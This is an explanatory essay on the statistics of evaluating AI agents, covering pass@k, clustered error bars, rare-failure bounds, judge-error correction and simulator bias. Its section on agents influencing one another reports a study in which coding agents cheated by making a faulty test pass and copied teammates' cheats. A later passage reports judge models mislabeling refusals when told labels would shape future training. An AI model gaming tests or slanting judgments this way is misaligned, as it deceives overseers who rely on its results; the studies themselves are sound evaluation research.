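Pass@1 is the probability that an agent succeeds on a single attempt at a task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task with a 70% success rate and independent attempts, pass@k is 1 − 0.3ᵏ and pass^k is 0.7ᵏ:

| Attempts (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
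| 3 | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 16.8% |

Pass@k suits work that somebody can easily check and retry, such as code with good tests. Pass^k is the right measure for refunds, because five customers with the same problem get one attempt each, and the airline wants all five attempts to succeed.

A tester has to estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. If the agent succeeds in 7 of 10, the standard method is to count how many of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain only successes. There are 21, so the estimate of pass^5 is 8.3%. That is about half the true value for a task with a true success rate of 70%, so an estimate from ten runs of one task can be far off. The method's errors average out over many tasks, whereas raising each observed success rate to the fifth power gives estimates that are too high on average.

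Pass@k and pass^k can also distinguish agents with the same overall score. A refund agent that always succeeds in 32 scenarios and always fails in 8 scores 80% on both pass@5 and pass^5. One that has an 80% chance of succeeding on each run of every scenario scores 99.97% on pass@5 and 32.8% on pass^5.

Real agents fall in between. In a scaffold called R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would have been 87.9% and its pass^5 0.5%. Its chance of success must therefore differ greatly from task to task.

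### How far scores move

Those figures come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agents (three models, each in two scaffolds) on the whole benchmark ten times at each of two temperatures, producing 60,000 trajectories. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent scored anywhere from 28.8% to 32.4% with nothing changed between runs. A developer who tested the old version on a bad run and the new version on a good one could report a three-point improvement that didn't exist.

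A power analysis estimates how many repeats a tester needs to detect a real difference of a given size. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test that would wrongly find one between equal agents 5% of the time. If σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the difference to detect, each agent needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)² passes.

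The median σ in the study was 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point gain therefore takes about 9 passes per agent. Halving the gain quadruples the number of passes, so detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36, or 18,000 task attempts. These counts account only for chance variation between passes on the same 500 tasks. Running that many passes can show whether one agent is better on those tasks, but not whether it would be better on others.

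Results are even noisier for a team with a single job for an agent, because the team can't average over 500 tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts late flights. They scored each result by the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They paired three agents with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the best agent from the worst would have taken 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

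A few runs were still useful for getting a good program. Making three attempts and keeping the best one that followed the rules raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as the whole gap between pairings. Checking for rule violations before choosing the best attempt matters because the 10 runs out of 312 that broke the task's rules about data included the seven highest scores.

Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, measured how far off a score from only a few runs can be when a language model controls a simulated robot. They ran each of 54 task variants 50 times and got an overall score of 34.59 out of 100. They then drew six of the 50 runs for each variant, recalculated the score, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these scores ranged from 30.65 to 38.51.

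Their main results, from a slightly different setup, used six runs per task. An open-weight model scored 31.39 in their new scaffold, against 28.97 for GPT-6 Astra in another team's. Luck could easily explain that 2.4-point gap, but it could hardly explain the 20 points by which GPT-6 Astra beat the same open-weight model when both used the new scaffold.

### The error when runs share a scenario

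The refund agent succeeded in 3,200 of 4,000 runs. The simplest way to put an error bar on the 80% is to treat the runs as 4,000 independent coin tosses. The standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is then

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 4,000) = 0.0063, or 0.6 points.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so this one would be 78.8% to 81.2%. But the 4,000 runs cover only 40 scenarios. If the agent misunderstands the rule on dead passengers' tickets, it will fail in most of the 100 runs of that scenario, and the later failures will add little information beyond the first few.

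To allow for this, let n be the number of runs, m the number per scenario, and σ² the variance of a single run's outcome, scored as 1 or 0. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. If all the runs were independent, the variance of the total number of successes would be nσ². Each run also has m − 1 companions in its scenario, and every such pairing adds ρσ². The total variance is therefore nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the success rate:

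(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. With 100 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The effective sample size is 4,000 / 30.7, or about 130 runs, and the standard error is √(0.16 / 130) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval now runs from about 73% to 87%.

For the agent that succeeds 80% of the time in every scenario, runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0, so the naive error bar is right. The correlation is 1 for the agent that always succeeds in 32 scenarios and always fails in the other 8. Its 4,000 runs give only as much information about its overall success rate as 40 independent runs would, and its standard error is 6.3 points.

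The right error bar depends on the managers' question. It is 3.5 points if they want to generalize to similar scenarios that the team might have written instead. If they are asking only about these 40 scenarios exactly as tested, it is at most about 0.5 points, because the choice of scenarios no longer adds random error. Neither figure includes bias common to all the scenarios, such as that from a lenient judge.

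The correlation can be well above 0.3. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times per question and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding facts across documents. They treat a high correlation as a good sign because it means the agent behaves consistently, but it also means each repeat adds less information about the overall rate. At a correlation of 0.7, the airline's standard error would be 5.3 points. Yet the paper's first formula for a confidence interval treats every repeat as independent, a practice Miller had warned against a year earlier.

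The correction can be large on real data. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the naive one on a reading test with several questions about each passage. It was 1.9 times the naive one on a math test that asks each question in ten languages, much as the airline words each request in five ways. The ratio of 1.9 implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question.

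The airline can calculate the standard error without estimating the correlation separately. It takes the success rate in each scenario, finds the standard deviation of those 40 rates, and divides by √40. Here the standard deviation would be about 22 points, which again gives a standard error of 3.5. With so few scenarios, an interval based on this figure is probably a little too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on the normal distribution understate the uncertainty when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points.

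### New scenarios or more repeats

The same formula shows how the airline should spend its runs. The table keeps the success rate at 80% and the correlation at 0.3:

| Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 3.8 points |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 3.5 points |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 3.5 points |
| 80 | 50 | 4,000 | 2.5 points |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 1.2 points |
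| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.6 points |

With 40 scenarios, increasing the number of runs from 400 to 40,000 reduces the error by less than half a point. Repeats average out the random variation within each scenario, but they don't reduce the error that comes from which 40 scenarios the team happened to write. Doubling the number of scenarios reduces the error more than any number of extra repeats.

A run costs ten cents, but someone has to think up each new scenario and work out the right answer. The new scenarios also need to differ substantially from the existing ones. If a language model produced 400 scenarios by changing the names and dates in the first 40, they would behave much like more repeats of those 40.

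Repeats are better for finding out which scenarios cause trouble. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the correlation ρ to measure how reliably n runs distinguish one configuration from another within a task. Here ρ is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between configurations, and the reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is nρ / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. If ρ is 0.3, one run has a reliability of 0.3 and ten runs have 0.81.

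The error also shrinks when the airline compares two versions of the agent on the same 40 scenarios. If each version has a standard error of 3.5 points and the team treats the results as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 5.0 points. But a scenario that is hard for the old version is usually hard for the new one, so the team can reduce the error by calculating the difference within each scenario and averaging those differences. If the two versions' scenario rates have a 0.8 correlation, the error falls to 2.2 points. Miller recommends this paired comparison because it needs no extra runs.

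### What zero failures can show

Suppose that in all 4,000 runs the refund agent never paid anyone who had failed the identity check. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 4,000 independent runs, the bound is 0.075%.

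*R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, gives the number of clean trials, meaning trials without a failure, needed to show that a failure rate is below a given level: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that ordinary test sets are therefore big enough to be informative about failures that happen once in a hundred attempts. For a failure that happens once in a million attempts, a tester would need about three million clean trials.

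All of these numbers assume that the runs are independent. With an effective sample of 130, the airline's bound rises from 0.075% to about 2.3%, so the same clean record is compatible with one wrongful payment in every 43 requests. Even that bound relies on a guess that wrongful payments have the same correlation, 0.3, as ordinary successes and failures. The team can't measure the correlation between wrongful payments when it hasn't seen any. If the agent always pays wrongly in some kinds of scenario and never in others, the sample is effectively 40 and the bound is 7.2%.

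The choice of what to count can change a published bound in the same way. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test of an evaluation method that produced no false alarms. The upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 13.9% if the test is counted as 20 components, and 5.4% if it is counted as 54 combinations of component and operating condition. The paper bases its safety claim on the count of 20 components.

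For this reason, the zero and near-zero results that AI developers publish can be hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) collected examples. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, and Anthropic's counted tasks that each allowed 30 attempts. Neither result can be used directly in the 3/n formula. A "0%" published without a count gives no bound.

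### Estimating a rare failure

When failures are rare, a plain random sample wastes most of its runs on cases where nothing goes wrong. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that it takes ten million runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value.

Stratified sampling reduces the waste by testing the risky cases more often and then weighting the results by how common those cases are in real use. Suppose 1% of the airline's callers fail the identity check. A random sample of 4,000 requests would include about 40 from these callers. The team instead runs 2,000 requests from these callers and 2,000 from everyone else. It finds 100 wrongful payments in the first group, or 5%, and none in the second. The estimated overall rate of wrongful payments is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.05%.

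If the runs are independent, the risky group's share of that estimate is accurate to within about a tenth. The random sample would have produced only about two failures, too few for that precision. But the other group's failure rate could still be as high as 3/2,000, or 0.15%, even with no failures in its 2,000 runs, and that group makes up 99% of requests. The overall rate could therefore be near 0.2%, with most of the wrongful payments going to callers the team considered safe. The estimate also depends on the risky group actually making up 1% of requests and on the simulated callers in each group resembling the real ones.

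Importance sampling extends the idea from a few groups to every possible input. The tester draws inputs from a distribution Q that favors likely failures, instead of the distribution P found in real use. Each failure is then weighted by P/Q, the input's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. If 1 in 1,000 real requests mentions a death in the family and the test raises that to 1 in 10, a failure on such a request counts as 1/100 of a failure. Adding up the weighted failures and dividing by the number of runs gives an estimate of the real failure rate that is correct on average.

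This works well when failures are concentrated. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school math problems by changing the names and numbers. On a problem about juggling, 82% of the model gpt-oss-20b's errors came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The researchers start with a uniform sample, find which values go with failures, and sample those values more often in the next round. For the same precision, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling in the best case and about 16 times fewer in another.

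The estimate is correct on average only if Q gives some probability to every input that can fail. If the airline's test never mentions a death, no weighting can recover the failures in those calls. Giving those calls too little probability also makes the estimate unreliable. If Q gave them a probability of 1 in 100,000, most samples would contain none and the estimate would be too low, but a single failure in one would count as 100 failures and make the estimate far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. To limit it, Kim and colleagues draw some of their inputs from P. Their method also needs some failures to learn from, so they left out the cases where failures were too rare to find.

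The airline's more basic difficulty is that nobody knows the probability that a customer will send a particular email. In the math problems, Kim and colleagues chose the values and knew the probability of each. The airline can estimate how common broad features are, such as a failed identity check, so stratified sampling is more practical. A failure found by an improvising auditor has no known P or Q, so it can't be weighted.

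### When agents influence one another

In the examples so far, runs resembled each other because they shared a scenario. Agents that can see each other's work also become alike by copying. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer, so every correct program fails it. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at the tests. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or cheat by making that test pass.

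Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Whether an agent cheated therefore depended far more on its teammates than on chance. The effect also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat.

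Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on the same problem for five rounds and saw the previous round's code from six neighbors, none of it marked as accepted. Every network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

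The experiment's sample is smaller than its total of 9,167 agents suggests, because that total counts 2,292 agents once in each of four rounds. The agents were in 12 networks that worked on only two problems. On the second problem, nobody cheated in 3,055 observations. If these observations were independent, the 3/n rule would put the rate of cheating below 0.1%. But the rate reached 30% on the first problem, with the same model and the same rules.

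Comparisons between types of network have the same weakness. Cheating reached 34% in networks with randomly arranged links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbors were also each other's neighbors. There were only a handful of networks of each type, and one early cheat in the right place can change a whole network, so the agents' results aren't independent. An 8-point gap would look statistically significant with a few hundred independent agents of each type, but Vaid says this design had little power to detect it.

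The evidence that agents copy each other is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on comparing a few networks. In the smaller experiments, Vaid gave separate agents the same problems and varied only what they saw of a teammate's work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that Google DeepMind saw something similar in a swarm of 100 research agents, where one agent's exploit spread through a shared library.

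This would affect the airline if its refund agents kept a shared file of past decisions. One unjustified refund early on could become a precedent for hundreds of later ones, so a test of 4,000 conversations with the same file would show only once how such a file develops. The team could instead start with an empty file 20 times and run 200 conversations each time. That would give 20 independent results from the same number of conversations, and the error bar should reflect the spread among those 20 success rates.

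## Errors that more runs do not remove

Independent runs can all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the airline's simulated customers always give their booking number when asked, but many real customers can't find theirs. The agent then succeeds with 80% of simulated customers but only 70% of real ones. This 10-point overestimate is a shared bias, like the airport scale's extra 2 kilograms.

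### Bias and variance

Let θ be the success rate with real customers, and let X be the estimate that a sweep produces. If the team repeated the whole sweep many times, writing new scenarios each time, the estimates would scatter around some average μ. The expected squared error is then

E[(X − θ)²] = (μ − θ)² + E[(X − μ)²].

The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. (The cross term from expanding the square, 2(μ − θ)E[X − μ], is zero because X equals μ on average.) Adding runs or scenarios lowers the variance, but the bias doesn't depend on the number of runs.

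For the refund agent, μ is 80% and θ is 70%, so the bias is 10 percentage points. The table assumes that runs sharing a scenario have a correlation of 0.3, as before, and that each sweep gives a result of exactly 80%. The last column is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Standard error | 95% interval | Typical distance from the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
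| 10 | 10 | 7.7 points | 65% to 95% | 12.6 points |
| 40 | 100 | 3.5 points | 73% to 87% | 10.6 points |
| 400 | 10 | 1.2 points | 78% to 82% | 10.1 points |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.6 points | 79% to 81% | 10.0 points |

Only the small pilot's interval contains the real rate. The larger sweeps' estimates are slightly more accurate, but their narrower intervals make them look far more accurate than they are.

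Bias does less harm when the team only wants to compare two versions of the agent. If the simulated customers raise both scores by 10 points, the difference between the versions is still correct. But the bias may differ between versions. Suppose a new version can look up a booking from the passenger's name. This would help real customers who have lost their booking number, but the simulation would show no gain because no simulated customer loses one.

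### Where the error comes from

The gap between the reported rate and the rate in real traffic is the sum of three errors:

- Judge error is the reported rate minus the rate that the same runs would get with correct labels.
- Simulator error is that correctly labeled rate minus the rate with real customers in the same scenarios.
- Scenario error is the rate with real customers in those scenarios minus the rate in real traffic.

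Judge error and simulator error need separate tests. To test for judge error, staff can relabel a random sample of trajectories against the payment records without seeing the judge's labels. The sample has to include runs that the judge passed, which people rarely read. To test for simulator error, people can play the customers in the same scenarios with the same agent, as in the study by Zhou and colleagues, while staff label the outcomes of both the human-played and the simulated runs.

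Staff can check for scenario error by drawing 200 of last month's requests at random and matching each one to a scenario in the sweep, or to none. The share of requests that match each scenario shows how much weight it should get. If 30 requests match nothing, the sweep leaves 15% of the traffic untested. If the agent succeeds on 80% of the rest, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 68% to 83%.

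A single comparison between the reported success rate and the real one can't rule out errors, because errors can cancel. Suppose the agent succeeds in 80% of simulated runs but only 70% of runs with real customers, and the judge wrongly fails one successful run in eight and never passes a failed one. The reported rate would be 0.80 × 0.875 = 70%, the same as the real rate. Fixing the judge would then raise the reported rate to 80% and make the sweep less accurate.

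Published error bars often account for none of these errors. Those of Lynch and colleagues, for example, leave out judge error. If their judge misclassified a certain kind of action as sabotage, it would probably do the same in another 20 runs, and the error bars would not widen.

The same study found that judges can make very large errors of this sort. The researchers took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked other models whether Sonnet had complied. The right answer was always no. When the prompt warned that transcripts marked non-compliant would help train future models not to refuse in such cases, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the warning applied to the compliant label instead, Mythos Preview was wrong in 16.7% of calls. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11.1% of calls under the first warning.

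These figures show that one sentence in a judge's prompt can change its error rate by almost 70 percentage points, an effect that repeated calls with the same prompt would not reveal. They can't be used to rank the judges, because the researchers had picked refusals that Claude models were likely to approve of. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it declined to choose.

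### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If a team knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the reported rate. The judge's sensitivity is its true positive rate (the share of successes it recognizes), and its specificity is its true negative rate (the share of failures it catches). A run can get a success label because it succeeded and the judge recognized this, or because it failed and the judge missed it. Adding the two probabilities gives

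observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

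In the earlier example, the judge working from simulated tool results had a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 87.5%. Its verdicts gave a success rate of 75.5% for an agent whose true rate was 80%. The correction recovers the true rate: (0.755 + 0.875 − 1) / (0.913 + 0.875 − 1) = 0.630 / 0.788 = 80%.

The denominator, 0.788, is Youden's J, a standard measure of a test's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the outcome. The judge also shrinks real differences by this factor, so a true improvement of 10 points would show up as 7.9. This judge overstates the rates of agents whose true rate is below 59% and understates the rates of those above it.

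The team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from runs that people have checked, which adds uncertainty. With 100 checked successes and 100 checked failures, the correction would have a standard error of 3.0 points even if the number of simulated runs were unlimited. Most of that error comes from the sensitivity estimate, because most of the agent's runs are successes. Checking 150 successes and 50 failures instead would reduce the standard error to 2.6 points.

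Lee and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, using 1,000 test cases, 200 checked ones, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The uncorrected intervals almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

### Rare violations

The same equation gives an uncomfortable result when the judge is looking for something rare. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong person in 0.1% of runs. The judge catches 90% of these violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. The observed rate is

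0.90 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.0109, or about 1.1%,

which is eleven times the true rate. In 100,000 runs there would be 100 violations, of which the judge would flag 90. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 clean runs. About 92% of all flags would therefore be false.

The observed rate also barely changes when the agent's behavior does. If the true violation rate doubled to 0.2%, the observed rate would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%. If the agent never paid the wrong person, the observed rate would still be 1%.

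The correction gives (0.0109 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.1%, which is the true rate, but the result is very sensitive to errors in the false positive rate. If the team took that rate to be 0.9% instead of 1%, it would estimate violations at 0.21%, about twice the true figure. If it used 1.1%, the estimate would be slightly below zero. Estimating a 1% false positive rate with a standard error of 0.1 points takes about 9,900 runs that people have confirmed are clean.

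Having people read the flagged runs takes much less work. After reading all 1,089, staff would have identified the 90 real violations, and the false positive rate would no longer matter. They would still need to know the judge's sensitivity to account for the 10 violations it missed.

### When the correction goes wrong

A weak judge makes the correction unstable, because the formula divides by J. This multiplies random error in the observed rate by 1/J, so the error doubles at a J of 0.5 and grows tenfold at 0.1.

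A judge can agree with people at a high rate and still be seriously biased. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with the true labels 90% of the time can misstate an agent's score by up to 10 points in either direction, because all its mistakes may go the same way. If it overrates one agent and underrates another, the two would have to differ by more than 20 points for their ranking to be reliable.

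A weaker model can rank better ones in exactly the wrong order. Suppose it grades yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key, and the other models correctly answer every question it does, plus some it gets wrong. Those extra correct answers are marked wrong because they disagree with the key, so the best model gets the lowest score.

A correction for the judge's errors on one agent works for other agents only if the judge is equally accurate for each. Teams often want to reuse one correction because checking runs by hand is expensive. Suppose a new version of the refund agent also succeeds in 80% of runs, but writes more convincing messages when it fails, so the judge's specificity drops from 87.5% to 67.5%. The observed rate rises from 75.5% to 79.5%. If the team applies the old error rates to the new version, it gets a corrected rate of 85.1%, which increases the false gain from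 4 points to about 5.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case in real data. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points behind. Correcting each model with its own error rates gave an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead, which was too wide to show which model was better.

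Checking whether J differs between the models would have given a clear warning in biology. On a set of math questions, it gave no warning, even though the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, but only as warning signs, because they can't certify a result.

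The judge's accuracy can also vary between kinds of run. According to Lee and colleagues, the correction still works if the agent succeeds more often in the sweep than in the checked runs, as long as the judge's accuracy on each kind of outcome is the same in both. It can fail if staff checked the judge on simple delay claims but the sweep contains many bereavement cases, which the judge scores less accurately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of its method that allows the judge's error rates to differ between groups of outputs. Adding judges helps little when they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine provided about as much information as two independent judges.

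### Tuning a simulator to fit

Even with a perfect judge, the simulator error would remain. The obvious response is to adjust the simulator until its results match some real ones. Engineers have long done this with computer models of physical systems, setting each model's unknown parameters to the values that best fit their measurements.

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, argued that this ignores the model's own faults. Their method allows for a difference from reality that remains even at the best-fitting values. In symbols,

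measurement = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + random error,

where η is the simulator's output, x is the set of known conditions, and θ now stands for the parameters to tune. The discrepancy, δ(x), is the difference between the simulator and reality under those conditions.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) shows what happens without this term. In its example, a machine produces 0.65 units of work per unit of effort at low effort, but friction takes a growing share as effort increases. The simulator leaves out friction and models work as a straight line, whose slope is the parameter to tune. Fitted to 11 measurements at moderate to high effort, the slope is 0.533 with a standard error of 0.023. With 91 measurements, it is 0.528 with a standard error of 0.007. The extra data shrinks the standard error without moving the estimate closer to the true value of 0.65, which is now about 17 standard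 errors away instead of 5.

The airline could do something similar. Suppose its agent succeeds with 80% of patient simulated customers and 40% of impatient ones, and the sweep used only patient ones. When the team learns that the real rate is 70%, it makes a quarter of the simulated customers impatient, and the simulator now gives 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. The rates now match, but the original 10-point gap came from the missing booking numbers. If the team then builds an agent that handles impatient customers as well as patient ones, the simulator will predict 80%, but the rate with real customers will stay at 70%.

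Adding a discrepancy term doesn't by itself reveal the cause. The team could explain the 70% with no impatient customers and a discrepancy of −10 points, with one impatient customer in eight and a discrepancy of −5 points, or with one in four and no discrepancy. All three explanations fit the overall rate exactly, and collecting more real results of the same kind won't show which is right.

The discrepancy term is still useful for prediction close to the existing data. In *Learning about Physical Parameters*, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) represented the machine's discrepancy as a flexible curve with no assumed cause. Predictions were correct within the measured range, but the method recovered the true slope only when they added realistic knowledge about the discrepancy. In O'Hagan's account, this knowledge was that the discrepancy starts at zero and becomes more negative as effort increases.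 More measurements within the same range didn't improve predictions outside it.

For the airline, a prediction about next week's ordinary refund requests to the same agent is within the range, but one about a new version of the agent or the first big storm of the winter is not. The team would learn more by counting the impatient customers and those without a booking number in recordings of real calls than by tuning either feature until the success rate came out right.

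### A few real results to correct many simulated ones

Sometimes the team needs only the real success rate and not the cause of the gap. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates that rate by combining many cheap results with a few real ones. The team runs a small random sample of tasks both ways, measures the average gap, and adds it to the result of the large simulated sweep:

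estimate = simulated rate in the sweep + average of (real result − simulated result) on the paired tasks.

Suppose the airline takes 100 further tasks and runs each once with a real customer and once with a simulated one. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the real score minus the simulated score is −1, 0 or 1 on each task. Only the simulated-customer run succeeds in 18 tasks, only the real-customer run succeeds in 8, and the outcomes match in 74. The mean difference is −10 points, with a standard deviation of 50 points. Applying this correction lowers the estimate from 80% to 70%.

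The standard error has to combine the uncertainty of the sweep, 3.5 points, with that of the gap, 50/√100 = 5 points, which gives √(3.5² + 5²) = 6.1 points. The 95% interval is now 58% to 82%, which is wider than the original 73% to 87% but includes an allowance for the simulator's bias.

The method works even if the simulator is poor and nobody knows why, but the 100 tasks must be a fair sample of the tasks the airline cares about. The real results must also be labeled correctly. If a lenient judge labels both the simulated and the real runs, its errors on the real runs will bias the estimate, so staff should check those runs against the payment records.

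### How much real data this saves

In this example the airline would do better to ignore its 4,000 simulated runs. If 70 of the 100 real attempts succeeded, those alone give an estimate of 70% with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 4.6 points, compared with 6.1 points for the combined estimate.

An improved version of the method avoids this loss by giving the simulated results a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1:

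estimate = real rate on the 100 tasks + λ × (simulated rate in the sweep − simulated rate on the 100 tasks).

In this form, the sweep shows whether the 100 tasks were unusually easy or hard. If simulated customers got their refund in 84% of those tasks but in only 80% of the whole sweep, the tasks were probably easier than average, and the estimate should come down a little. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. With the airline's numbers, the best weight is about 0.2, which gives a standard error of 4.4 points. That is 0.2 points lower than the standard error from the real runs alone.

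They help so little because simulated success correlates only weakly with real success on the same task (ρ = 0.33). Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using this kind of random sample can make the real results worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times their number, however many simulated results it adds. For the airline that factor is 1.12, so its 100 real runs can be worth at most about 112. If ρ were 0.76, they could be worth up to 240.

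Their main result is that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when a judge's labels are right at least half the time but no more often than the model it judges succeeds. Such a judge can at most halve the number of real labels a team needs. High agreement isn't enough to make a judge informative. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, a judge that passes every run is right 95% of the time, but its labels contain no information about which runs failed.

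The proof applies to any cheap yes-or-no substitute for a real result, including a run with a simulated customer. The airline's simulated outcomes match the real ones in 74% of tasks, which is more often than the agent succeeds (70%), so the factor-of-two limit doesn't strictly apply to them. The saving is still far below a factor of two because the correlation is low.

In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible savings factor from yes-or-no labels stayed below two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often well below two. Larger savings are also possible when checking a result is much easier than producing it. For example, looking up whether a refund went through is far easier than handling the request, so a judge with access to the payment records could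 exceed the limit. Simulating a customer is harder, because the run has to predict what would have happened with a real person.

Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the judge correction. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than a direct estimate from the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

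Correcting with real data also doesn't make a very poor judge reliable. In Fiedler's biology example, the weighted method correctly showed Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8. Its 95% interval, 5.9 to 23.7, excluded the true value.

The airline would need about 525 real runs without the simulator, or about 470 with it, to bring the standard error for real customers down to 2 points. A simulator good enough to halve the number of real runs needed would bring it to about 260.

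## When agreement counts as evidence

Correcting a sweep takes real results, and a team that has few of them often relies on agreement instead. Suppose the airline wants to know whether its refund agent is safe, by which it means that fewer than one in a thousand callers who fail the identity check get paid. The team tests the agent in ten configurations, which differ in the wording, the simulated user and the judge's prompt, and each one reports "safe." The team would probably reason like this:

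1. Each configuration is more likely to report "safe" if the agent is safe than if it isn't.
2. The configurations make their mistakes independently.
3. All ten report "safe."
4. So the agent is probably safe.

The team can check the third statement against its results. The first is usually plausible, although it would be false for a configuration whose judge passes every run. The argument depends most on the second, and ten matching reports don't support it, because configurations that share a flaw would match too.

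### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics behind this reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied the reliability of majority votes in 1785. Suppose there are M voters, where M is odd, and each is right with probability p. If they err independently, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(M, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than M/2,

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right.

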